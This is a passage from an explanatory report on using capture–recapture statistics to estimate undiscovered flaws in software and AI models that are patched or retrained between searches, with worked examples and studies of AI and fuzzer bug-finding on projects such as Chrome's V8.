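# Estimating remaining flaws while a system is being patched, updated and retrained

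## Estimating undiscovered flaws from repeat finds

Capture–recapture is a family of statistical methods for estimating the size of a population that can't be counted in full. Biologists developed it for wildlife. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later catch a second batch. The share of marked animals in that batch roughly equals the share of the population they marked the first time. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many flaws remain in a program after several people or tools have searched it. If independent searches find mostly the same flaws, few others probably remain, whereas little overlap suggests that many are still undiscovered.

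The number of undiscovered flaws affects practical choices, such as whether to release a product or pay for another audit. The security writer Bruce Schneier had asked in 2014 whether software vulnerabilities are dense or sparse, and *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015), a column for security practitioners, connected that question to estimation from repeat finds. Removing one vulnerability from six is a real improvement, but removing one from six thousand makes no measurable difference.

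Fewster's *A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture* divides the field by whether the population changes during the study. A closed population has no births, deaths, immigration or emigration in that time, and the researcher wants to estimate its size, N. An open population has some of these changes, so the researcher may also have to estimate how many members survive from one capture to the next and how many join. The flaws in a program that developers patch and extend between searches form an open population, as do the flaws in an AI model that its developer retrains.

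Ecologists write each animal's record as a string of ones and zeros, which they call a capture history. The same notation works for flaws: 01001 stands for a flaw that the second and fifth of five searches found and the other three did not. In a closed population every zero is a miss, but in an open one a zero may also mean that the flaw had not yet entered the program or had already left it. Much of the difficulty of open-population models is telling these cases apart. The goal is to estimate the number of flaws with the history 00000, which never appears in any log.

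| Term | Meaning for software or an AI model | Wildlife counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | One distinct defect, vulnerability or recurring failure; the unit of the count | Animal |
| Search | One inspection, audit or test campaign | Trapping occasion |
| Find | The detection of a flaw in one search | Capture |
| Repeat find | A find of a flaw that an earlier or parallel search had already logged | Recapture |
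| Logged flaw | A flaw on record, which later searchers would recognise | Marked animal |
| Detection probability (p) | The chance that a given search finds a given flaw that is present | Capture probability |
| Survival probability (φ) | The chance that a flaw present after one search is still present at the next | Survival |
| New flaws (B) | Flaws that enter between two searches and are present at the second | Births and immigration |
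| Loss on capture | The known removal of a flaw because a search found it | Animal not released after capture |
| Unequal detectability | Differences between flaws in how likely a search is to find them | Heterogeneity |

### The two-search estimate

Let the first search find n1 flaws and the second n2, and let m be the number that both found. A fraction m/n2 of the second search's finds was already on the log. If the second search drew evenly from all N flaws, that fraction should be close to the share of the whole population that the first search had logged, which is n1/N. Setting the two fractions equal and solving for N gives

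N = n1 × n2 / m

Ecologists call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. In Geer's example, someone catches and bands 41 frogs in a pond, then comes back a week later and catches 62, six of them banded. The estimate is 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424 frogs.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the same formula from a two-by-two table of flaws: those found by both inspectors, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. For the frogs, the first three cells hold 6, 35 and 56, and the fourth is unknown. If the two catches are independent, the ratio of frogs caught to frogs missed in the second catch should be the same among frogs caught the first time (6 to 35) as among frogs missed the first time (56 to the unknown number). The unknown number is therefore 35 × 56 / 6, or about 327. Adding the 97 different frogs that were caught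 gives the same total as before, 424.

More than three-quarters of that total consists of frogs nobody has seen, and the whole inference hangs on six bands. With five banded frogs in the second catch the estimate would have been 508, and with seven it would have been 363. The asymmetry is a general one. Because m sits in the denominator, an unluckily small overlap pushes the estimate up further than a luckily large one pulls it down, so that in small samples the formula runs too high on average. With no overlap at all it gives no answer. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

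N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the frogs, Chapman's version gives 42 × 63 / 7 − 1 = 377, and Geer recommends it over the plain formula. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated code inspections by two people and found Chapman's version the most suitable of the estimators they compared. Each simulated document had 30 flaws, and they ran 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of flaw difficulty and inspector skill.

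They judged an estimate by whether it led to the right decision about inspecting again, which is a more lenient test than whether it matched the true number of flaws. Suppose a document has 30 flaws, the inspectors find 20, and the organisation wants inspections to catch at least 57%. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24, which implies that the inspectors caught 83%. They actually caught 67%, so the document passes either way. An estimate can be some way off and still lead to the right decision, provided the true percentage caught is not close to the threshold.

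For any other use, the estimate has to be reported with its uncertainty. The standard variance formula for Chapman's estimate is (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)], which gives the frogs a variance of 13,230 and a standard error of 115. Estimates of population size have a long upper tail, so Fewster advises an asymmetric interval for N, obtained by dividing and multiplying the estimate by the same factor. Here the factor is about 1.8, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 210 to 680 frogs. This interval covers only sampling error and is valid only if the assumptions hold.

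### What the estimate assumes

The estimate relies on four assumptions. The first is closure, which means that the same flaws are present during both searches. Second, a searcher who finds a flaw that is already logged must recognize it as the same one, just as a count of banded frogs requires that no band falls off. Third, the searches must be independent, meaning that finding a flaw in one doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Fourth, every flaw must be equally easy to find within any one search.

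The two searches need not be equally good. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes four models. M0 assumes that every inspector has the same chance of finding every flaw. Mt lets inspectors differ in skill, Mh lets flaws differ in difficulty, and Mth allows both. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate belongs to Mt, so it can combine results from a strong team and a weak one, as long as the strong team is better at finding all kinds of flaws, not just certain kinds.

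Violations of independence and equal detectability bias the estimate by changing m, the overlap between searchers. If the searchers talk to each other, or if some flaws are so obvious that everyone finds them, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. In the frog example, if such an effect had doubled the overlap from six to twelve, the plain formula would have given 212. If the searchers specialise, one in memory errors and the other in access control, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

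Evidence from AI bug-finders suggests that inflated overlap is the more likely problem when the searchers are language models. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents audit 20 open-source repositories as they stood at the start of 2025, and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Within the same type of bug, repeated runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Other models also tended to find and miss the same bugs as Luna. They found 87% of the maintainer-fixed bugs that all nine Luna runs had found, and 5% of those that every Luna run had missed; random picks within each bug type would have given 12–17%. Two AI audits are therefore a poor substitute for two independent searches, even when the models come from different companies. A two-search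 estimate based on them would probably be too low, perhaps by a lot.

### From wildlife to design reviews and code inspection

Briand and colleagues trace the method's first use in software to Harlan Mills in 1972. Mills proposed planting artificial flaws in a program before testing and measuring what share of them the testers found. The planted flaws corresponded to marked animals. Later critics objected that planted flaws are much easier to find than natural ones, which makes testing look more thorough than it was. In 1973 S. L. Basin replaced the planted flaws with a second tester and treated the first tester's finds as the marked ones, which is the design used today.

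The method became a research topic of its own at Bell Labs. Design reviewers there had been expected to find between a minimum and a maximum number of faults per page, and researchers wanted a measure that depended on the document being reviewed. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's introduction into software inspections to 1992. In the early Bell Labs studies, reviewers read a design separately before meeting, and the researchers estimated the number of flaws from the overlap in what they found. Nobody knew how many flaws the designs really had, so the researchers could only ask the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible. The reviewers thought so, but their opinion is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate.

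In *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, Vander Wiel and Votta (1993) acknowledged that the assumptions used to count wildlife do not match design reviews, and simulated what happens when those assumptions fail. The maximum-likelihood estimator, which picks the total number of flaws that makes the observed overlaps between reviewers most probable, could perform poorly when some flaws were harder to find than others. It performed satisfactorily once they sorted the flaws into a few groups of similar difficulty and estimated each group separately. Geer reports that, for this to work, each group has to be large enough that more than one reviewer finds some of its flaws.

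Later studies tested the estimators against known totals. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, reported that the unmet assumptions led to underestimates of the remaining flaws. Briand and colleagues also found that the estimates tended to be too low when software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center inspected requirements documents containing between 15 and 29 known flaws. They found no estimator accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and recommended a jackknife estimator, which extrapolates from the numbers of flaws found by one inspector, two inspectors and so on, and allows for flaws of unequal difficulty. This verdict on small teams is harsher than El-Emam and Laitenberger's on Chapman's formula, but Briand's group measured the error in the count, whereas El-Emam and Laitenberger measured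 the quality of a yes-or-no decision in simulated data. The harsher verdict is therefore the better guide for someone who has to publish a number.

Briand and colleagues note that closure holds in an inspection because all the inspectors usually read the same document. It also held in the NASA experiments, where nobody corrected anything between readings. We can call each document a frozen version, meaning one release, or one snapshot of a model, that stays unchanged through several searches.

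Plenty of real reviews follow another pattern, in which programmers correct the faults found in one search before the next begins. Harel and Kantorowitz's *Estimating the Number of Faults Remaining in Software Code Documents* describes an industrial project in which a programmer and a team leader read a module together, the programmer corrected the faults they found, and the pair read it again a week or two later. In one module, they found 14, 5, 3 and 1 faults over four rounds. Properly corrected faults could not be found again, so there were no repeat finds to count, and any estimate had to come from the decline in new finds, as in the removal method that Geer also describes. Neither pattern fits when developers fix some flaws between searches, leave others and also write new code.

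### Deciding what one flaw is

Unlike frogs, flaws don't come already divided into individuals, so the estimate depends on how the analyst divides them. For example, a file reader might crash on nine test files because of three missing length checks, all of which result from one habit, trusting the length that a file declares for itself. The analyst could count nine flaws, three or one. Any of these counts is acceptable, but an estimate that mixes them is meaningless.

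For a system under repair, the root cause is usually the best unit to count, because it is what a patch removes. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives identifiers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, takes a similar approach. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) instruct the organisations that assign identifiers to consider whether two problems can be fixed independently. If a buffer overflow occurs only when an integer overflow does, the two count as one vulnerability. When the assigner cannot tell whether problems are independently fixable, the rules favour a single identifier. Flaws in an AI model cannot be matched to a line of code, so they need to be described by behaviour, such as a recurring failure on a defined family of inputs.

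The next step is to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. Paina and colleagues count two reports as a match if resolving the root cause behind either would also resolve the other. They had a language model apply this test to pairs of reports. Merging the matches reduced 27,737 findings from ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna to 7,472. On a set of reports containing 67 expert-confirmed matches, the matching model identified 65 or 66 in each of five trials and added at most one false match. All its errors involved three pairs where people could reasonably disagree about whether one fix would resolve both reports.

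That is good accuracy for single pairs, but chains of matches are harder to handle. Report A may match B, and B may match C, while A and C have little in common. Paina and colleagues merged every such chain into one finding, which is simple and repeatable but can combine distinct flaws. A stricter rule would leave duplicates unmerged. The choice directly affects m. Overlooking two of the six matches in the frog example would raise the estimate from 424 to about 636, and inventing two would lower it to 318. Human inspectors face the same problem. In the NASA data, one defect could show up in several places in a document, and two people had to reconcile the inspectors' lists before anyone could count the defects.

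Reports that describe no real flaw can also inflate the estimate. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) proposes counting only findings that have been confirmed, deduplicated and tied to the release in question. In the PROBE study, a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the agents' findings that matched no maintainer fix, leaving about one in six unconfirmed. If a sixth of each search's findings were false, and the two searches had no false findings in common, the plain two-search estimate would be more than 40% too high.

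Even with a clean definition, a program may have no finite total number of flaws. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) argues that vulnerabilities in code are countably infinite, and that it is better to ask how common the various vulnerabilities are, and how that interacts with where the software runs, than how many remain. Estimating a total is difficult in practice even if that proof is wrong. Paina and colleagues fitted three standard curves to the timing of maintainers' fixes and extrapolated to estimate how many bugs in the snapshots maintainers would ever fix. The curves fitted the observed 18 months about equally well but gave totals of 13,030, 15,089 and 747,859. Data on the flaws that people do find provide very little information about flaws that are almost never findable. A capture–recapture estimate is therefore best read as covering the flaws that searches like the ones behind it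 had a realistic chance of finding, and its author should describe those searches.

### Deciding what counts as a death or a birth

In capture–recapture terms, a flaw dies when it leaves the system. Sistany counts a flaw as fixed only when it is no longer present in the shipped product, so a mitigation, such as a firewall rule that blocks the known attack, does not qualify. This rule suits a capture–recapture count because the searches examine a particular build. A patch that is in the developers' repository but not yet in that build has not removed any flaw from it. Deleting a module removes every flaw in it, including those that nobody had logged. The bug tracker has no record of these unlogged flaws, so an analyst who counts closed tickets will miss their removal.

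When a feature is disabled but its code still ships, a flaw in that code is alive under Sistany's rule, yet a tester who exercises the running program cannot reach it. If someone later switches the feature back on, the flaw becomes reachable again, but the standard open-population models treat departure as permanent. It is simpler to use the same configuration for all the searches and exclude any flaw outside it from the population.

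When a patch only partly fixes a flaw, the CVE rules let the assigner treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability or keep it under the old identifier. Either option works for a catalogue, but the choice changes the estimates of φ and B, because a new identifier counts as one death and one birth, while keeping the old one counts as survival. Merging or splitting identifiers, which the rules also permit, has a similar effect on old data. If a rule changes, whoever maintains the log should also apply the new rule to every earlier search.

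New code and faulty patches produce births, and successful repairs can too. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, compare a bug to a closed door because the code behind it cannot run, and bugs in that code cannot surface, until someone fixes the first one. A program that crashes at login, for example, hides every fault on the pages after login. The newly exposed faults count as births if the population is defined as the flaws that a user or tester could trigger. If it is defined as all flaws in the code, they were already in it, with a detection probability of zero until the repair. Counting only triggerable flaws is more workable, since no search can supply evidence about flaws it could not reach. Paina and colleagues similarly left out bugs whose triggering inputs the software did not yet support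 on the date of the snapshot.

Some births happen without any change to the system. The CVE rules allow assigners to recognise a new vulnerability when growth in computing power makes an old cryptographic algorithm insecure. Under the same rules, updating a dependency (a library that the product relies on) never counts as a vulnerability in the product, even if the library has vulnerabilities of its own, because the library's identifier already covers them. An estimate for a shipped product must still count them, because an update that brings a flawed library into the build adds a flaw to the build.

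Placing a flaw before or after a given date is itself error-prone. Paina and colleagues traced 3,345 candidate bugs to code in their snapshots, but an AI agent with access to the revision history rejected about a quarter of them as absent at the time. The researchers then reviewed 100 bugs from the final set by hand and rejected 12, some because the date was wrong and others because the description did not match a real defect. An AI reviewer had rejected 17 of the same 100, only six of which were among the 12 rejected by hand.

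### Four quantities that go by the same name

People who ask how many flaws are left may mean any of four quantities. *Remaining flaws* are all those present now, logged or not. *Undiscovered flaws* are the remaining flaws that no search has logged. The number of flaws that *ever existed* during the study includes those that no longer exist. The fourth quantity is the probability that the next use of the system encounters a flaw nobody has seen.

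Remaining flaws include both undiscovered flaws and the backlog of known, unfixed ones. Sistany argues that cheap automated discovery is making this backlog the main problem. A known flaw that ships exposes users just as an unknown one does. From the PROBE results, Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the agents reported would stay unfixed for at least a decade. A large audit can therefore sharply reduce the number of undiscovered flaws without changing the number of remaining flaws.

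Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue for estimating the probability that a user will encounter an undiscovered defect. Ten defects that users can reach only through an obscure configuration menu threaten fewer people than one defect on the sign-in screen, and a count doesn't reflect this difference. They estimate the probability as the share of user encounters that involved a defect seen exactly once, which is a form of the Good–Turing estimate. A manager can use this probability to decide whether to release, but still needs the counts to estimate how much repair work remains.

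An invented example shows how the four differ. Release 1 of a booking program contains 40 flaws, and a first search logs 12 of them. Before release 2, the developers fix nine of the 12. They also delete an old module, which removes four flaws that nobody had found. Their new code introduces seven flaws, and one of the patches introduces another. A second search, on release 2, finds ten flaws: one of the three logged flaws that the developers had not fixed, and nine that had not been logged. Nobody has fixed anything since. Suppose that one of the flaws still undiscovered, on the sign-in page, affects one use in 200, that each of the others affects one use in 10,000, and that no use is affected by more than one of them.

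| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining flaws | 40 − 9 − 4 + 8 | 35 |
| Undiscovered flaws | 35 remaining, less 3 old and 9 new logged flaws | 23 |
| Flaws that ever existed during the study | 40 + 8 | 48 |
| Chance that the next use meets an unseen flaw | 1/200 + 22/10,000 | 0.72% |

Of the 48 flaws that ever existed, 21 are on the log and four disappeared before anyone saw them, so 23 remain undiscovered, rather than the 27 given by subtracting only the logged flaws. If someone now finds and fixes the sign-in flaw, the number of undiscovered flaws falls from 23 to 22, while the chance of meeting one falls from 0.72% to 0.22%.

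The developers cannot see any of this directly. Their records show 12 flaws found in the first search, ten in the second, and one found in both. From these counts, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of about 70 flaws, twice the number in release 2 and well above the number that ever existed. The estimate is too high mainly because nine of the 12 flaws logged in the first search were no longer in the system during the second.

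## How repairs and new flaws distort a two-search estimate

Chapman's formula gave an estimate of about 70 flaws in the booking program when only 35 were present. The direction and rough size of such an error depend on how many flaws are present at the second search and how many of the logged flaws remain.

### What the formula measures when flaws come and go

Suppose the first search logs n1 flaws, and a share s of them is still in the system at the second search. Let N2 be the number of all flaws then present, including new ones, and p the second search's detection probability. The second search should find about p × N2 flaws, and about p × s × n1 of these should be repeat finds. The Lincoln–Petersen formula then gives

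n1 × (p × N2) / (p × s × n1) = N2 / s

Both n1 and p cancel out. More thorough searches reduce the scatter around N2/s but do not bring N2/s closer to the true number. In the booking program, N2 was 35 and three of the 12 logged flaws had survived, so the formula tends to 35 / 0.25, or 140. The plain formula gives 120 from the actual records. Chapman's version gave a lower estimate because its correction is very strong when there is only one repeat find.

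The table applies N2/s to a program that has 200 flaws at the first search.

| Change between the searches | N2 | s | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| A random 20% of flaws disappear | 160 | 0.8 | 200 |
| 40 new flaws enter | 240 | 1 | 240 |
| A random 20% disappear and 40 new flaws enter | 200 | 0.8 | 250 |
| Developers fix 40 of the 50 logged flaws | 160 | 0.2 | 800 |

When flaws are removed at random, as when old modules are deleted without regard to the log, logged and unlogged flaws disappear at the same rate. The share of flaws that are logged stays the same, so the estimate is right for the date of the first search but 40 too high for the second. If new flaws appear and none are removed, all the logged flaws are still present at the second search, and the estimate is right for that date.

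When some flaws are repaired and others introduced between the searches, the estimate is wrong for both dates. If each flaw survives with probability φ and B new ones enter, then N2 = φN1 + B and s = φ, where N1 and N2 are the numbers of flaws present at the first and second searches. The estimate therefore tends to N1 + B/φ. In the table it reaches 250, although the program had 200 flaws on both dates and only 240 ever existed. A steady flaw count across releases is therefore not evidence that the population is closed.

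These results agree with *Robustness of closed capture-recapture methods to violations of the closure assumption* (Kendall, 1999), which compares the estimate with the superpopulation, meaning every animal present at some point in the study. If capture probabilities vary only with time, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is unbiased for the superpopulation when animals only arrive or only leave. It is biased when each animal can enter once and leave once, as flaws usually do.

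Kendall also found that completely random movement in and out of the study area adds no bias but makes the estimate less precise. The software equivalent would be 200 flaws behind feature switches, each with an even chance of being reachable in any given search. On average, 100 flaws are reachable at the second search, including half of those already logged, so the formula gives 100 / 0.5, or 200. But switches usually stay where somebody last set them. If 80% of the logged flaws were still reachable, the estimate would fall to 100 / 0.8, or 125, which matches neither the 100 reachable flaws nor the 200 in the code. Kendall likewise found bias when an animal's presence depended on whether it had been present the time before.

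An analyst can't tell from the records of two searches whether repairs or new flaws have distorted the estimate. The records supply three counts, and the closed model has three unknowns (the population size and a detection probability for each search), so no data are left to test the model's fit. *A closure test for time-specific capture-recapture data* (1999) describes a chi-square test of the closed model against an open one, but the test needs more than two searches. With only two, evidence about closure has to come from other sources, mainly the record of what developers changed.

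### Repairs aimed at the logged flaws

Developers mostly repair the flaws they know about, so s falls much faster than N2 and the estimate rises as the program improves. In the last row of the table, 200 flaws are present, the first search logs 50, and the developers fix 40 of those. Suppose the second search finds half of the remaining 160 flaws, including five of the ten logged flaws that are still open. The formula gives 50 × 80 / 5, or 800, which is five times the number that remain. If the developers had fixed only ten flaws, the estimate would have been about 238, and if they had fixed 25, it would have been 350.

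Counting only the logged flaws that are still present at the second search corrects the estimate. If ten logged flaws remain and the second search finds 80 flaws, including five of those ten, the estimate is 10 × 80 / 5, or 160. The method also works if new code has added flaws, provided they are as easy to find as the old ones. With 30 new flaws, 190 would be present, the second search would find about 95, and the estimate would be 10 × 95 / 5, or 190. The corrected figure estimates all flaws present at the second search, including those already found. In the example without new flaws, subtracting the ten logged flaws and the 75 first found in the second search from 160 leaves 75 undiscovered.

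Repairs also reduce the estimate's precision, and the correction cannot restore it. Chapman's formula applied to the ten open flaws gives about 148, with a standard error of 36, or 25% of the estimate. If the developers had held back their patches until after the second search, the formula would have used 50 logged flaws, 100 finds and 25 repeat finds, and given 197 with a standard error of 23, or 12%.

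The corrected estimate also assumes that the ten flaws left open are as easy to find as the rest. Developers rarely choose at random which repairs to postpone, and they may well leave obscure flaws for last, so the order of repairs can also cause unequal detectability. If the ten were half as easy to find as other flaws, the corrected estimate would roughly double.

A flaw can remain after its ticket is closed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 write patches for six complex vulnerabilities. Few patches closed every known route of attack without damaging the program's behaviour, and many closed only some of the routes. If eight of the 40 repairs in the example had failed, 168 flaws would be present. The second search would find 84 of them, including five of the ten known to be open and four of the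 eight that the developers believed they had fixed.

An analyst who counts only ten logged flaws but all nine repeat finds gets 10 × 84 / 9, or about 93, which is far too low. Counting only the five repeat finds among those ten flaws gives 10 × 84 / 5, or 168, which is correct. Retesting all 50 logged flaws on the new build before the second search is better still. This would give 18 confirmed survivors and nine repeat finds, so the estimate would still be 168 but would be less affected by chance.

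If the developers fix all 50 logged flaws, s is zero and the plain formula divides by zero. Chapman's version still returns a number, which makes it more dangerous here. Suppose the second search finds 75 of the remaining 150 flaws. Chapman's formula gives 51 × 76 / 1 − 1, or 3,875, if the analyst uses the 50 original finds. It gives 75, the number the second search found, if the analyst uses the zero logged flaws still open. Neither figure contains any information about how many flaws remain, so the analyst needs a method that works without repeat finds. If some logged flaws survive and there are three or more searches, the analyst can enter the repairs as known losses in an open-population model.

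### Two bug-finders on Chrome's JavaScript engine

Google runs two automated bug-finders on V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, which generates large numbers of test programs to provoke failures. BigSleep uses a language model to review new code and write a test case for each bug it finds. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), written for Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, compares what the two tools reported between April and September 2026. BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli 37, with an overlap of 25%. Groß warns that comparing reports this way tends to underestimate overlap, which dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put at roughly 60%.

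The production figures come from a system under constant repair. Fuzzilli usually starts testing new code within a few hours, while BigSleep runs once a day. If one tool reports a flaw and an engineer fixes it before the other tool reaches it, the tracker shows that only one tool found it.

A repair can hide the fact that a second report was a repeat find. Groß describes a Fuzzilli report that ClusterFuzz, Google's automated system for testing and filing crashes, opened on 11 May and closed the same day because the test case no longer caused a failure. The report was probably a duplicate of an earlier one. ClusterFuzz had missed the match because the two crashes looked slightly different, and the fix for the earlier bug then stopped both. Nobody marked the later report as a duplicate. If the earlier one had come from BigSleep, the comparison would have left out a repeat find.

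It would be a mistake to put the 25% straight into the two-search formula. An overlap percentage gives m only once its denominator is known, and the choice matters a great deal with 45 and 37 finds:

| If 25% were the share of | Shared finds (m) | 45 × 37 / m |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct vulnerabilities found | about 16 | about 102 |
| BigSleep's 45 | about 11 | 148 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | about 9 | 180 |

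The 45 and 37 are also unsuitable as n1 and n2. The trackers held 441 BigSleep reports, 95 of them classed as vulnerabilities, and 316 Fuzzilli reports, 178 of them so classed. Groß then kept only reports that had led to at least one fix and that nobody had marked as a duplicate or as intended behaviour. This filter is sensible for comparing how much useful work each tool does, but it can discard the repeat finds that capture–recapture needs. A Fuzzilli report marked as a duplicate of a BigSleep report drops out of Fuzzilli's total, when the flaw should count for both tools.

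The 60% can't simply replace the 25% either, because it covers vulnerabilities reported since 2023, while the counts of 45 and 37 come from six months of production finds. For the same reason, the gap between the two percentages doesn't measure how many repeat finds the repairs removed, though it does suggest how large the problem could be. If the overlap were a share of one tool's finds and both counts stayed fixed, raising it from 25% to 60% would divide the estimated total by 2.4.

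Some of the low overlap is probably real. Groß concludes that, whichever figure is right, a substantial portion of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two approaches. Searchers can also differ widely when no repairs come between them. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the company Echo in which three AI models examined the same version of three open-source projects. Of the 121 distinct potential issues that remained after validation, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one model. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't show whether repairs removed the repeat finds or the searchers were looking for different things. To tell which, the analyst has to check which logged flaws were still there to be found.

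### Rediscovery rates and the time a flaw stays open

Earlier evidence on repeat finds comes largely from bug trackers, which sometimes record that a second person has reported a known vulnerability. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 vulnerability records, almost all of high or critical severity. Of these, 340 had at least one duplicate from a different finder, a rediscovery rate of 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system.

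These figures correct the first version of the paper, by Herr and colleagues, which put rediscovery at 15–20% within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had relied on the duplicate labels in Chrome's database. ClusterFuzz had generated many of those duplicates automatically, and others were repeated reports from one person, so neither kind counts as a find by an independent search.

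A rediscovery rate is the share of distinct vulnerabilities with at least one duplicate, which is different from the fraction m/n2 in the two-search formula. A vulnerability with ten duplicates counts the same as one with a single duplicate. The rate comes from an unknown number of people who searched for different lengths of time, so nobody can estimate the total number of flaws from the 12.7% rate without further data.

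The rate also depends on how quickly developers fix flaws. Herr and colleagues point out that a tracker can record duplicates only between the first report and the public patch, because afterwards a finder has little reason to report the flaw. Suppose all flaws were equally easy to find, each with a 0.1% chance of rediscovery per day while it stayed open. About 1.2% of flaws open for 12 days would have a duplicate, compared with 7.8% of those open for 81 days.

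Those two periods are close to the average patching times that *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The paper compares stable releases, which the public uses, with development releases, which mainly testers use.

| Releases | Mean time to patch | Share rediscovered | External reporters |
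|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 80.7 days | 8.63% | 1,297 |
| Chromium, development | 12.4 days | 4.26% | 198 |
| Firefox, stable | 73.6 days | 9.27% | 413 |
| Firefox, development | 103.4 days | 12.37% | 285 |

Within each browser, releases that were patched more slowly had a higher rediscovery rate. In Chromium, the stable releases also had more than six times as many external reporters, so patching time may not explain the whole difference. In Firefox, the development releases had fewer reporters but more rediscoveries.

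To allow for patching, Atefi and colleagues estimated the chance of rediscovery in each week among only the vulnerabilities that were still unpatched. On this measure, rediscovery was more likely in development releases than in stable ones. Chromium's raw shares were in the opposite order, at 4.26% for development releases and 8.63% for stable ones. Taken at face value, those shares would suggest that flaws in development releases were harder to find, but they seem to have been easier to find.

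Even among unpatched vulnerabilities, the chance of rediscovery fell quickly with time. In the curve Atefi and colleagues fitted to the Chromium data, the daily chance on day 30 is about a tenth of that on day one. Easy flaws are rediscovered early, while difficult ones can stay hidden for a long time, so a short window mostly records repeat finds of easy flaws.

The same patching records can supply s for a two-search estimate. Atefi and colleagues found that developers patched 20% of vulnerabilities within five days of the first report. If a second search had begun five days after each report, s would have been about 0.8, and the formula would have given 1.25 times the number of flaws then present. A longer delay would have inflated the estimate further.

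Rediscovery depends on more than patching time. Herr and colleagues compare their results with a RAND Corporation study of vulnerabilities that a private group had kept secret. RAND found that only 5.8% became public through someone else's discovery within a year, even though keeping a flaw secret should leave others more time to find it, since the vendor has no report to act on. Herr and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two results to the data and the questions asked. RAND's sample was meant to resemble the arsenal of a sophisticated state, while theirs came from reports that anyone could make to a vendor.

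Repeat finds may become harder to observe as disclosure deadlines shorten. Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). In Herr and colleagues' Android data, 13.9% of vulnerabilities had been rediscovered after one month and 20.2% after three. If the record had stopped at one month, nearly a third of the vulnerabilities rediscovered by three months would have seemed to have only one finder.

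AI tools may push the rate the other way. *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026) summarises an August talk by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel. He said maintainers very often receive nearly identical reports at almost the same time, and linked this to finders using the same public AI systems. Such duplicates arrive before a patch can prevent them, but they do not come from independent searches.

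## When every flaw is fixed as soon as it is found

When developers fix every flaw as soon as someone finds it, an analyst has to estimate the total from the decline in new finds, an approach ecologists call a removal design. If a second search of equal effort finds far fewer flaws than the first, the first probably found a large share of the total.

### Estimating the total from falling finds

Suppose a program contains N0 flaws and each search finds any given flaw with probability p. The first search finds n1 = p × N0 flaws, and the developers fix them all. The second search can find only what is left, so n2 = p × (N0 − n1). Subtracting one from the other gives n1 − n2 = p × n1, which means that p = (n1 − n2) / n1. Dividing n1 by this value of p gives

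N0 = n1² / (n1 − n2)

In an example from Geer, a first hunt removes 78 frogs from a pond and a second hunt of the same length removes 57. The second catch is 27% smaller, so each hunt catches about 27% of the frogs present, and the pond held about 78 / 0.27, or 290, at the start. Subtracting the 135 caught leaves about 155.

This estimate depends on a difference of 21 between two counts that both vary by chance. Its standard error is about 117 by the usual large-sample formula. If the hunters had instead banded and released the first 78 frogs, a second hunt would have caught about 78 again, 21 of them banded, and the standard error of Chapman's estimate would have been about 43. The removal formula also divides by zero if the second search finds as many flaws as the first, and gives a negative estimate if it finds more.

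The method works best when each search finds a large share of the remaining flaws. The first two readings of Harel and Kantorowitz's module found 14 and 5 faults, so the formula gives an estimate of 14² / (14 − 5), or about 22 faults in total. The readers had found 23 by the end of the fourth reading.

Equal effort is the hardest condition to meet. Take a program with 200 flaws and searches that each find 25% of the flaws remaining. The first finds 50, the second should find 37 or 38, and the estimate is 200. If the second team is slightly better and finds 30% of the remaining flaws, or 45, the estimate rises to 500. If it finds only 20%, or 30, the estimate falls to 125. The estimate also falls when some flaws are harder to find than others, because the first search removes the easy ones and leaves mostly difficult ones for the second.

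### How new flaws hide the decline

Suppose that B new flaws enter between the two searches. The second search then finds p × (N0 − n1 + B) flaws, and the difference n1 − n2 shrinks from p × n1 to p × (n1 − B). Since n1 = p × N0, the formula now tends to

N0 / (1 − B/n1)

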